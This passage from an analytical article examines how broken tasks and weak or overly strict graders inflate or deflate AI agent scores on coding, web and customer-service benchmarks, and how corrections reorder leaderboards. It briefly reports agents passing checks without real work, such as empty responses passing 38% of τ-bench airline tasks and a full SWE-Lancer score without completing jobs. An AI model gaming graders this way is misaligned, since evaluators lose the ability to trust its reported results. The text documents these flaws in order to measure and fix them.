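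Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 89.7% on the new version. That is below 95.5%, but with 39 tasks the margin of error runs from 76% to 96%, so the drop may be chance. With CORE-Agent, the same model scored 82.1% on the new version, up from 42% on the old one. The tasks and the grading script both changed between those two results, and the scaffold may have too. Software versions alone can change scores substantially. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher in one version of OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in a later one.

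### Web, desktop and customer-service benchmarks

For web benchmarks, the evidence is mostly error rates, which can be used to estimate how much scores would rise. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes an audit of 150 failed attempts on five benchmarks. The verdict was wrong in 15.3% of them, either because the grader rejected good work (10.7%) or because the task was broken (4.7%). On WebArena, which often grades by matching text, the grader had rejected good work in 21.7% of the audited failures. If that rate held for all WebArena failures, correcting these errors would raise a score of 60% to about 69% and a score of 90% to about 92%.

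Those estimates leave out tasks wrongly marked as passed, and correcting WebArena can remove passes as well as add them. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on the agent of that name, corrected 71 faulty labels and replaced the judge. The new judge is more lenient on the 45 tasks that previously demanded an exact match and stricter on the 176 tasks where an answer could pass just by containing certain text.

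WebArena Verified makes a similar mixture of changes. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), it uses audited tasks and reference answers, and graders that always return the same verdict on the same work. Scores on it may still cover different sets of tasks. *Web$hell* (2026) used 789 of the 812 tasks because its team could not download the Wikipedia data that the other 23 needed.

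Publishing both the raw and corrected scores is a better way to show the effect of a correction. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reports both scores after a review of every failed attempt on a version of WebArena. The reviewers changed a verdict only when there was evidence that the agent had met the requirements.

The OSWorld repair has no such pair. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes two months of work by about ten people on more than 300 reported problems. They mostly changed graders and left the instructions alone. For example, the grader for a task that involves joining two data files now accepts any sensible treatment of the header rows. Other changes could lower scores, such as a new requirement to use only the built-in features of the image editor GIMP.

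XLANG Lab ran agents again on the repaired version but did not list their old scores beside the new ones. It also moved the benchmark to cloud machines, so any difference between an agent's old and new scores would combine the effects of the repairs and the move. On its project website, *OSWorld*, the lab asks users of the new version to compare their results only with the new scores.

Better agents have raised the top score on OSWorld-Verified, which was 60.8% at its release in July 2025. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists a top score of 90.2% in August 2026. Even after the repairs, Wang and colleagues' auditor found major faults in 16% of the repaired tasks. Epoch AI estimated that serious errors invalidate about 10% of OSWorld's tasks.

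Correcting τ-bench could easily lower scores, because the agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks. The auditor flagged only five of the τ² telecom tasks. If an evaluator removed all five, an agent's score of 80% could rise to at most 83.7%.

### Why the rises differ in size

The measured rises range from about 5 to 18 points:

| Benchmark | Change | Score before | Score after |
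|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Removed 78% of tasks | 16% | 33.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Removed about 36 tasks with major faults | 79.2% | 84.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Removed about 100 flagged tasks | 79.2% | 90.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Removed tasks with major faults | 82.2% | 87.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Removed all flagged tasks | 82.2% | 90.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Repaired 28 of 89 tasks | 75% | about 80% |
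| CORE-Bench Hard | Re-graded eight tasks and removed one | 77.8% | 95.5% |

The Terminal-Bench 2 repair figures come from the fitted line, and the others are the scores of single agents.

The number of tasks changed does not explain the differences in score gains. Correcting nine CORE-Bench tasks, a fifth of the benchmark, added almost 18 points, while repairing nearly a third of Terminal-Bench's tasks added five. The CORE-Bench maintainers were checking one strong agent's answers, so almost every correction turned a failure into a pass. The Terminal-Bench maintainers repaired tasks whether or not a particular agent could do them, so their result is better evidence of how repairs affect agents in general.

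How much a score rises also depends on the agent's ability. GPT-4o passed only a third of the SWE-bench tasks that remained after screening, so its score doubled only because OpenAI had discarded most of the benchmark. A strong agent passes most sound tasks, so broken tasks make up a larger share of its failures.

Auditors' errors can add to a rise in scores or hide part of it. If the reviewers' 63% agreement on minor faults also held for trajectory mode, about 24 of the 64 SWE-bench Verified tasks with only minor faults would be sound. If an evaluator restored those 24 and the leading entry passed them at the same 42% rate as the other minor-fault tasks, its score would fall from 90.8% to about 88%. Missed faults can hide part of a rise. On the strict count, the auditor missed a third of the faults the maintainers identified in Terminal-Bench 2, so some of the 37 unflagged tasks that the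 leading SWE-bench Verified entry still fails may also be broken.

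## Scores that fall when weak tests are strengthened

Adding tests to a grader can only lower scores or leave them unchanged, because a solution that already failed will still fail. How far scores fall depends heavily on who writes the new tests. On SWE-bench Verified, one set of extra tests lowered the scores of 30 leading entries by an average of 0.7 points, and another set lowered them by 14.6.

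### Why the tests in a pull request accept wrong patches

A developer writes tests for a pull request to confirm that an existing fix works. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro attributes overly strict tests to this habit, because a test written for one specific change may fail other correct changes. The habit also produces tests that are too weak, because the developer has no reason to test for mistakes that the fix does not contain. A benchmark needs tests that catch mistakes nobody had made when the tests were written.

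The task django-10973 is an example. Django has a command that opens a PostgreSQL session and passes the user's password to a separate program. The issue asks for this command to use Python's `subprocess.run` and put the password in an environment variable called `PGPASSWORD`. Environment variables can hold only text, so the gold patch converts the password with `str(passwd)`. The original test uses the password `secret`, which is already text, so the test gives the same result with or without the conversion.

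*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports 25 patches from leading agents that pass the tests without converting the password to a string. If a settings file gives the password as the number 123456, those patches call `subprocess.run` with an integer and the command fails. Some developers would call this a bug, while others might say that the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords. Much of the disagreement over how far weak tests inflate scores is about cases like this one.

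*RoboBugBench* (2026) points out that OpenAI's reviewers measured only whether tests reject valid patches in 2024, not whether they accept incorrect ones. It also cites a study in which 77% of SWE-bench Verified tasks had at least one incorrect patch that passed the tests. Agents may rarely write those particular patches, so the figure does not show how inflated their scores are. To measure the inflation, researchers have to check the patches that agents submitted.

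### Tests written by a language model

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite. Given the issue, the original tests and an outline of the project's files, the model picks the three files most likely to need new tests, then particular functions and lines, and writes tests to insert there. The team generated 61 sets of tests per task, at a cost of about $1.60.

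An agent's patch that passes the original tests should get the same results as the gold patch on every new test. When the results differ, two authors inspect the tests and the patches and decide whether the original tests were too weak.

In a task from the plotting library Seaborn, for example, a curve-fitting function must handle missing values in its inputs, x and y. The original test covers only the case where both have missing values. A patch from an IBM agent removes the missing values from each input separately and raises an error if the two lengths then differ. The patch passes the original test but fails when only x has missing values.

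UTBoost exposed weak tests in 26 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Agents had 584 passing patches on those tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) failed the new tests.

The team also found faults in the parser, the script that reads the test log and records which tests passed. When a test's log entry ran over two lines, the parser could mistake a description such as "Regression for #9362" for the test's name. Fixing the parser changed the recorded tests for 271 tasks and exposed 79 patches that had wrongly passed. Two patches were in both groups, so the corrections removed 169 passes in all.

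The 45 leaderboard entries lost an average of only about 0.75 points. Eleven entries changed rank. Amazon's Q Developer agent had led with 55.0%, but it lost seven passes and second-placed devlo lost three, which left them tied at 53.6%.

UTBoost can test only tasks that at least one agent has passed, because it needs a passing patch to compare with the gold patch. This limit hardly matters for correcting existing scores, since a task that no agent has passed cannot have inflated them.

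### Comparing agents' patches with the human patch

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied all 877 passing patches from three agents that scored 62.2%, 60.2% and 53.0% on SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so the study first ran the rest of each project's existing tests. On average, 7.8% of the passing patches failed at least one test that the gold patch passes. In django-13279, one agent changed how Django encodes session data, so the existing function could no longer decode it. The extra tests lowered the three scores by an average of 4.5 points. This is strong evidence of real errors, because the projects' own developers wrote the tests, and the study excluded unstable tests and tests that checked only coding style.

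The three authors then built PatchDiff, a program that searches for differences in behaviour between an agent's patch and the gold patch. It traces the existing tests to find the functions through which they reach the changed code. For up to ten of these functions, it prompts GPT-4o mini to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It runs each test 20 times with each patch to remove unstable ones. PatchDiff found differences for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%).

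A difference is not always an error, so the authors inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

One of the wrong patches is for SymPy, a mathematics library. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy raised an error when creating an ordinary point, wrongly reporting that its coordinates were imaginary. The agent's patch removes this error by skipping the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation is off, so SymPy then accepts points that do have imaginary coordinates.

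In one undecided case, an agent fixed a crash that occurred when users saved a Matplotlib figure to a file. When a user reloads the figure, the `canvas` attribute is empty with the agent's patch but available with the gold patch. The issue does not state which result the user wants.

From this sample, Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that about 11% of passing patches are wrong, which inflates scores by roughly 6 points. That estimate counts none of the 51 undecided patches as wrong. If all of them were, the same calculation would put the inflation at about 18 points. The true figure depends mainly on what a patch should do when the issue doesn't specify the behaviour, and better tests alone cannot settle that.

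### Attacking the tests with deliberately wrong patches

SWE-ABS, whose first author also led the work on UTBoost, uses GPT-5 to strengthen tests in two stages. In the first, it tries to make the tests run all the code that a patch affects.

GPT-5 receives the issue, the gold patch and the original tests. Working in a copy of the project where it can run commands, it writes a broader set of tests and revises them until the gold patch passes. It then reviews its tests for requirements that only the gold patch would meet. In a task from the astronomy library Astropy, its first test required an exact error message. The revised test checks only for a few key words and the names of the relevant columns.

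Next, a program finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them. It measures which of these lines the tests run, and GPT-5 writes more tests for any they miss.

A test can run a faulty line without checking its result, so the second stage uses mutants, which are deliberately wrong patches that still pass the original tests. GPT-5 writes up to two for each task. In one task, the issue asks Astropy to read a file format's commands in upper or lower case. The format marks missing values with the word "NO", which the gold patch accepts in any capitalisation. The mutant accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No", and none of the original tests uses "No".

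Three language-model judgements, combined by majority vote, determine whether a mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it really behaves differently from the gold patch. On a sample of 100 mutants, the vote agreed with human labels 98% of the time. There are then two kinds of correction:

- If a wrong mutant passes all the tests so far, GPT-5 writes a test that the mutant fails and the gold patch passes.
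- If a mutant behaves the same as the gold patch but fails a test, GPT-5 loosens that test.

The loosening step is a weak check for overly strict tests. The prompt asks GPT-5 for wrong patches, so a correct mutant appears only when GPT-5 fails to follow the prompt, and that mutant can be nearly identical to the gold patch. In the example in the SWE-ABS paper, the only difference is a missing comment, so the mutant passes every test that the gold patch passes and cannot reveal an overly strict one.

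### How far the scores fell

The team took the 30 highest-scoring entries on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025, which had 11,041 passing patches in total. Of these, 2,184 (19.78%) failed the new tests. On 251 of the 500 tasks, at least one previously passing patch failed. The average score fell by 14.56 points, and the smallest fall was 10.6 points.

The five entries that had led the original ranking fared as follows, with ranks in brackets:

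| Entry | Original score | With UTBoost's tests | With SWE-ABS's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE, Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% (1) | 77.8% (1) | 62.2% (5) |
| live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% (2) | 76.8% (2) | 65.4% (1) |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% (3) | 75.6% (5) | 61.2% (8) |
| EPAM AI/Run, Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% (4) | 76.2% (3) | 63.8% (3) |
| ACoder | 76.4% (5) | 75.8% (4) | 61.8% (6) |

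All 30 entries changed rank. Sonar Foundation Agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet rose from eighth to second, an older TRAE entry fell from seventh to 18th, and the agent Bloop rose from 25th to 14th. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.82, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Some of this movement may be chance, since the 30 original scores were all within 8.4 points of each other.

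The team also re-graded 29 entries that use only a command line. Their original scores ranged from 8% to 74.4%, and with such wide gaps, no entry moved more than three places in the ranking.

These 29 entries also test the formula for measured scores, in which weak tests add w(1 − c)g to a score. If the chance g that a weak test accepts wrong work is the same for every agent, the weakest agents should lose the most points when the tests improve. They lost the fewest:

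| Model | Original score | With SWE-ABS's tests | Points lost | Share of wrong patches that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.0% | 5.6% | 2.4 | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 6.4 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 34.8% | 22.8% | 12.0 | 16% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.8% | 45.8% | 19.0 | 35% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.4% | 58.0% | 16.4 | 39% |

The figures in the last column are based on the assumption that every patch the new tests reject is wrong. On that assumption, 8% of GPT-4o's wrong patches had passed the original tests, compared with 39% of Claude 4.5 Opus's. Weak tests miss a larger share of strong agents' mistakes because those mistakes are harder to detect. So weak tests can inflate a score by more points as agents improve, at least until agents make few mistakes of any kind. In this group, scores fell most for models that had originally scored about 65%.

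On SWE-bench Pro, the team strengthened the tests for a random sample of 150 tasks that at least one of 13 agents had passed. The new tests rejected a patch on 97 of them, and scores on the sample fell by an average of 16.46 points. The fall across the whole benchmark would be smaller, because the sample excluded tasks that no agent had passed. Still, harder tasks do not guarantee stronger tests, and OpenAI's audit also found tests in SWE-bench Pro that check too little.

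### Why UTBoost found so much less

SWE-ABS ran UTBoost's tests on the same 30 entries. The tests rejected 105 patches on 10 tasks and lowered the average score by only 0.70 points. UTBoost had found weak tests in 26 tasks, but it checked patches from older agents. Newer agents may avoid some of the mistakes that UTBoost's tests were written to catch.

SWE-ABS's elaborate procedure accounts for only part of the difference. The team measured the effect of each stage:

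| Tests used | Tasks with a rejected patch | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's first set | 190 | 10.34 points |
| After adding tests for lines not yet run | 198 | 11.30 points |
| After adding tests against mutants | 251 | 14.56 points |

GPT-5's first set of tests accounted for about 70% of the total fall in scores, and the mutants lowered them by another 3.26 points. The main advantage over UTBoost was therefore a stronger model that could run and revise its tests, whereas UTBoost had GPT-4o follow a fixed series of steps.

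The size of the drop also depends on which model writes the tests. On a random sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5 and the open-weight model GLM-4.7 each produced tests that rejected patches on 31 tasks, but scores fell by an average of 19.4 points with GPT-5's tests and 15.9 with GLM-4.7's.

### When the new tests reject correct patches

A strengthened test may demand more than the issue justifies, and then it rejects correct solutions instead of accepting wrong ones. SWE-ABS inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found this fault in 53 tasks.

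One example is pytest-7205, in which pytest, a testing tool, crashed when displaying certain binary data. The gold patch fixes this with a function that shortens long values to at most 42 characters. GPT-5's tests enforced that limit, although the issue mentions none, so a patch that fixed the crash but displayed more text would have failed.

The team removed or rewrote the faulty checks, and the 14.56-point figure includes the corrected tests. When they kept the original verdicts for those 53 tasks, the new tests rejected 1,683 patches instead of 2,184, and the average fall was 11.22 points.

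The 53 tasks account for 501 rejected patches even after the team corrected their tests. That is about 9.5 per task, compared with 3.8 for the other 447. The original tests for the 53 may have been unusually weak, or the corrected tests may still be too strict. Until someone checks which is true, 11.22 points is the safer estimate.

Even that figure depends on the team's judgement that the remaining rejections are fair. Two members sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error and found 47 with faulty logic and 35 incomplete fixes, but they had no category for patches whose correctness is unclear. Wang, Pradel and Liu had put two-thirds of the patches they inspected in that category. Their patches merely behaved differently from the gold patch, so the two samples are not directly comparable, but a stricter definition of "wrong" would probably reduce SWE-ABS's count.

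Researchers who build training tasks for coding agents face the same problem, since a faulty test would teach an agent the wrong lesson. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a more cautious rule for adding tests. Two families of language models first judge each passing patch without seeing the gold patch or the tests. The researchers then turn the confirmed errors into new tests, and keep a test only if the gold patch and every patch not judged wrong still pass it. This keeps the new tests from rejecting correct patches that differ from the gold patch, as long as the models judge those patches correctly. When two of the authors checked 15 patches that the models had called wrong, one agreed on 10 of them and the other on 12.

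All these methods assume that the gold patch is right, which is not always true. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes strengthening thousands of training tasks. Its reviewing model found 307 tasks with both loose tests and a gold patch that did not resolve the issue. The project left these tasks out because checking a test against an inadequate gold patch shows little about the test.

Strengthening tests also corrects only one kind of error, incorrect patches that pass. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal, 2026) examines the opposite fault, tests that check details the task never states. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compared each task's description with its tests and flagged 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-bench Pro. The top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified had 2,186 failed patches on the flagged tasks, and 61% of these passed once the tests were relaxed.

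That is about 1,330 extra passes, or roughly 9 points for the average entry. SWE-ABS lowered the scores of a similar group of entries by 11 to 15 points. If both sets of corrections were right, they would largely cancel out, leaving scores about 2 to 6 points lower, or somewhat more if the strengthened tests rejected some of the restored patches. The original score would then be close to the correct one even though the grader had misjudged almost a quarter of the patches. But relaxed tests may let wrong patches through, so Aggarwal's 61% is probably an upper limit on the share of correct patches among those failures.

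### Whether a maintainer would accept the patch

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, used human reviewers rather than more tests to check AI-written patches. It recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches and decide whether they would merge each one into the project's main code.

The patches came from five models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and covered 95 tasks. The maintainers did not know which patches were AI-written. METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests and asked them not to penalise a patch for lacking tests of its own.

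The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without being told that these had already been merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers differ in their standards, and the maintainers did not have the automatic checks they normally rely on. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24.2 points lower under the maintainers' decisions than under the automatic grader. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the automatic grader.

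This gap reflects more than false acceptance. Maintainers rejected patches mainly because they did not fix the problem, broke other code, or were of poor quality. Only the first two reasons mean that the grader passed incorrect work, since a verbose patch that ignores the project's conventions can still do exactly what the issue asks. METR also notes that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review.

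The results for each project give some support to SWE-ABS. Scikit-learn had the smallest adjusted gap, at 18.3 points, and the smallest share of tasks on which SWE-ABS's tests rejected patches (28%). But pytest had a larger gap than Sphinx (43.1 points against 23.3), even though SWE-ABS's tests rejected patches on more of the Sphinx tasks.

METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 tasks, that the automatic grader had failed, and found valid patches for only one task. This seems to conflict with Aggarwal's result, in which relaxed tests accepted about a third of all failed patches from leading entries. But METR's sample was small and not random, and a maintainer can reject a patch for its style even if it would pass a relaxed test.

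The choice of standard greatly affects METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about 50 minutes using the automatic grader's verdicts and 8 minutes using the maintainers'. Both estimates are rough because most SWE-bench Verified tasks are short and METR had to extrapolate. The maintainers' scores also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic grader's, but METR considers this weak evidence because the difference depends on which models it includes.

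### Weak graders outside software engineering

While developing the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for people who build or use agent benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues tested the agent that passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks with empty responses. The checklist separates task validity, which means that an agent can succeed only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure, from outcome validity, which means that the grader passes an attempt only if the agent has succeeded.

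The airline tasks fail the first requirement because an agent can pass some of them by doing nothing. A stricter grader could check that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer why it refused the request.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. They found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of the jobs. WebArena's text matching overestimated agents' performance by 5.2%, but the audit of failed attempts showed that it also rejects good work.

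KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics processors, overestimated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. Its grader compares each program's output with a reference on random inputs, but the inputs were not varied enough. Zhu and colleagues give the example of ReLU, a function that returns zero for every negative number. If all the test inputs are negative, a program that always returns zero will pass.

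## Whether the ranking of agents survives

Correcting a benchmark changes almost every agent's score, but it changes their order only if it affects some agents more than others. Near the top of a popular leaderboard, a small difference is enough to change the order, because neighbouring agents are often only one or two tasks apart.

### When removing tasks swaps two agents

Suppose agent A scores S_A on a benchmark and agent B scores S_B, and A is ahead. An evaluator removes a share q of the tasks. A had passed a fraction r_A of the removed tasks and B a fraction r_B. Each new score is (S − qr)/(1 − q), so A's new lead is:

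S'_A − S'_B = ((S_A − S_B) − q(r_A − r_B)) / (1 − q)

B overtakes A only if this is negative, which means that:

S_A − S_B < q(r_A − r_B)

If agent A passes more tasks than agent B on the full benchmark, removing the flawed tasks puts A behind B when A's lead on the removed tasks is larger than its lead on the full benchmark, with both leads counted in tasks passed.

In the rank tables that Wang and colleagues published for SWE-bench Verified, the order of EPAM's agent and Warp reverses when all flagged tasks are removed, but not when only those with major faults are. EPAM had passed 384 of the 500 tasks and Warp 378. Judging by the scores, EPAM had passed about 34 of the 100 or so tasks with any flagged fault and Warp about 25, so removing them put Warp three tasks ahead. Of the 36 tasks with major faults, EPAM had passed seven and Warp eight, so removing only those widened EPAM's lead from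 six tasks to seven.

If r_A equals r_B, the order stays the same and the gap between the scores grows because it is divided by 1 − q. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rescored the top 30 entries of SWE-bench Verified on only the 209 tasks that some of the top 20 had passed and others had failed. The gap between first and 30th place grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points. Three neighbouring pairs swapped places. Each pair must include an entry from outside the top 20, because the top 20 had all passed or all failed each removed task. The wider spread added no information about which of two entries is better.

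The condition also implies that removing a share q of the tasks cannot reverse a lead larger than q, because r_A − r_B cannot exceed 1. Leaving out 16 of 500 tasks, as Epoch AI does, cannot reverse a lead of more than 16 tasks, or 3.2 points. A strong agent will therefore stay ahead of a much weaker one, but most of the leaders could change places, because the top ten on SWE-bench Verified are now within 3.6 points of each other.

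The rule is simpler for repairs and re-grading. A loses its lead if the correction raises B's score by more than A's score plus the original gap between them would allow, that is, if B's gain minus A's gain is larger than that gap. Terminal-Bench found that the repairs raised the scores of most of the agents it ran on version 2.1. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, 12.1%.

All this assumes that every task counts equally, which is not true of every benchmark. SWE-fficiency asks agents to make existing code run faster. It divides each agent's speedup by a human expert's and combines the ratios with a harmonic mean, which gives very low ratios much more weight. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, found that the ten worst of the 498 tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in an agent's score. For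 Claude Opus 4.5, a single task carried a third of the weight. Removing that task would raise the model's score by half, from 0.225 to about 0.34.

Chen and colleagues also rescored the same agents' work under a different rule. When they limited how much one slow task could lower an entry's score, six of the eight entries changed rank and 8 of the 28 pairs reversed order.

### Measuring a change of order

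Researchers usually summarise a reordering with a rank correlation, which falls from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

Spearman's coefficient depends on how far each agent moves. If n agents each move d places, it is:

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's coefficient is the number of pairs of agents that keep their order minus the number that reverse, divided by the total number of pairs.

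The five entries that led SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 can serve as an example. These are their places among themselves before and after SWE-ABS strengthened the tests:

| Entry | Original place | Corrected place | Places moved | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| live-SWE-agent | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| EPAM AI/Run | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
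| ACoder | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared rank differences add up to 14, so Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 84/120, or 0.3. Five agents make ten pairs. Six keep their order and four reverse, so Kendall's coefficient is (6 − 4)/10, or 0.2. Both figures are low, but the five original scores were within 2.4 points of each other, and Rovo Dev and EPAM had tied. A rank correlation gives a broken tie or a reversed one-task lead the same weight as a reversed 20-point lead.

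Over all 30 entries, Yu and colleagues report a Spearman coefficient of 0.98 for UTBoost's extra tests and 0.82 for SWE-ABS's. The SWE-ABS coefficient was 0.86 when they left out the 53 tasks where its tests had at first been too strict. UTBoost's tests changed the rank of 24 of the 30 entries even though the overall order barely moved, so counting changed ranks can exaggerate the effect.

In Wang and colleagues' tables, removing flawed tasks moved entries by up to eight places, though mostly by no more than two when they removed only tasks with major faults. EPAM's entry fell eight places, from fifth to 13th. It had originally led the 13th-placed entry by eight tasks, and the two tied after the removal.

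### How much reordering chance would produce

Removing tasks at random also reorders a leaderboard. Liu and colleagues found that two agents ranked next to each other in the top 30 of SWE-bench Verified typically get different results on 61 tasks, but one solves 31 of them and the other 30, so their totals differ by only one task.

If an evaluator removes 100 of the 500 tasks at random, about 12 of the 61 disappear, and luck determines how those 12 split between the two agents. The difference between the leader's loss and its neighbour's typically varies by about three tasks either way, which is more than the leader's lead. The two swap places about one time in three, and sometimes they tie. A reordering is therefore evidence about faulty tasks only if it is larger than random removal would cause.

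*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) compares agent rankings before and after tests are strengthened. It uses the 30 leading entries on SWE-bench Verified in September 2026 and the verdicts of SWE-ABS's tests on their passing patches. Of the 29 pairs of neighbouring entries, 18 had different original scores, and the corrected verdicts reversed the order of 8 of those 18. Kendall's coefficient between the original and corrected rankings was 0.51.

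They then deleted a random sixth of each entry's passes, roughly the share that the strengthened tests reject. This also reversed about 8 of the 18 pairs, and 95% of the random trials reversed between 4 and 11.

A leading agent passes about 390 tasks. If each pass has a one-in-six chance of deletion, the number of deletions typically varies by about seven from one trial to the next, and the difference in deletions between two agents varies by about ten. Agents next to each other in the ranking are only one or two passes apart, so random deletion would reverse each pair nearly half the time, or about nine of the 18 pairs on average.

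However, the share of passes that the strengthened tests rejected varied from 10.8% to 23.2% between entries, which is more than chance can explain. In 11 of the 18 pairs, the two entries' inflation differed significantly and by more than the gap between their scores. So weak tests favoured some agents, and this probably put some neighbours in the wrong order. But the neighbours' corrected scores were still too close for any statistical test to distinguish.

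On this result, neither the original leaderboard nor the corrected one shows which of two neighbouring agents is better. The comparison covers only neighbours, so it does not show that correcting the tests is pointless.

Graders that wrongly reject correct work could also reorder agents, but nobody has published each agent's false-rejection rate. Dong and colleagues simulated these rates instead. When every agent had the same rate, from 5% to 25%, no two neighbouring agents in the ranking became distinguishable. When the rates differed between agents, a neighbouring pair became distinguishable in at most 9% of the simulations.

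### Grouping agents into tiers

Dong and colleagues propose replacing ranks with tiers, groups of agents whose benchmark scores do not differ significantly. They go down the ranking from the top, adding each agent to the current tier unless it is significantly worse than that tier's leader, in which case it starts a new tier.

A simple test of each agent against the leader would find too many differences. The leader is the best of many agents, so its score probably includes some luck, and every extra comparison is another chance for a false alarm. Dong and colleagues therefore test all pairs together:

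1. For each pair of agents, they take the difference between the two results on every task, which is 1, 0 or −1. They average these differences and divide by the standard error, which gives a measure of how clearly the two agents differ.
2. On each task separately, they shuffle the results among the agents. The tasks stay as hard as before, but any real difference between agents disappears. They recalculate the measure for every pair and record the largest value.
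3. They repeat the shuffle many times. A real pair counts as different only if its measure is larger than the largest value in 95% of the shuffles.
4. They set aside the pairs that pass and test the rest again. With fewer pairs left, the threshold is lower.

In simulations with ten equally good agents, this procedure wrongly split the group 3% to 6% of the time. A more common correction, applied only to the comparisons made while moving down the ranking, wrongly split it 11% to 24% of the time.

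In September 2024, the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. The current top ten form one tier, although random resampling of the tasks splits them into two tiers more than half the time. The top ten on Terminal-Bench 2 also form one tier, while on OSWorld-Verified the seven agents in the top ten with public results for each task form two. The tiering procedure can find differences where they exist. When Dong and colleagues picked ten real SWE-bench entries 5.7 points apart, it put each in its own tier.

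Correcting SWE-bench Verified with SWE-ABS's verdicts shrank its top tier from 23 of the 30 leading entries to five. The 18 that dropped out were still almost indistinguishable from each other, with a significant difference in only one of their 153 pairs.

Strengthening the tests could not settle the order of neighbouring agents, but it did change which agents could plausibly be the best. Many of the 23 seem to have kept up with the leaders partly because weak tests accepted more of their wrong patches. This is the better evidence that faulty graders distort a ranking, but it has two weaknesses. First, Dong and colleagues treat SWE-ABS's verdicts as correct, though its tests may still reject some valid patches. If so, an agent whose patches resemble the human ones would look better than it is. Second, their random-deletion comparison covers the order of neighbours but not the size of the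 top tier, so it does not show how often chance alone would shrink the tier this much.

The number of tiers also depends on the rule used to group entries. Liu and colleagues compared pairs of entries with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where the two got different results and tests whether the split is more uneven than coin tosses would give. It found no significant difference within any of the 29 neighbouring pairs. Comparing each entry with its tier's leader gave three tiers of 8, 12 and 10 entries, or two tiers of 19 and 11 after a correction for the number of comparisons.

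The top tier of nearly the same leaderboard can hold 8, 19 or 23 entries, depending on how strictly the analyst guards against false alarms. Being in the same tier also does not prove that two agents are equally good. A benchmark may not distinguish agent A from B or B from C, yet still show that A is better than C.

### When a fault hits one scaffold and not another

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), hosted at Princeton University, runs many combinations of model and scaffold through one shared evaluation program. Its paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, describes 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. For τ-bench's airline tasks, HAL ran nine models in two scaffolds. Tool-Calling was written for the benchmark, and the Generalist is HAL's own scaffold for tasks of any kind.

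The Generalist scaffold trailed Tool-Calling by 13 points overall on the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution looks something up in the database or changes it. It was behind for eight of the nine models. On HAL's leaderboard page, *TAU-bench Airline*, o4-mini at high reasoning effort ranked first with 56% in one scaffold and 24th of 26 with 18% in another. A reader could reasonably have concluded that a general-purpose scaffold greatly reduces accuracy. Scaffolds often do make that much difference. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores differ by up to 29.8 points between scaffolds.

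*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) traced the gap to the grader. τ-bench calculates a result only when a conversation formally ends, which happens when the agent hands the customer over to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal.

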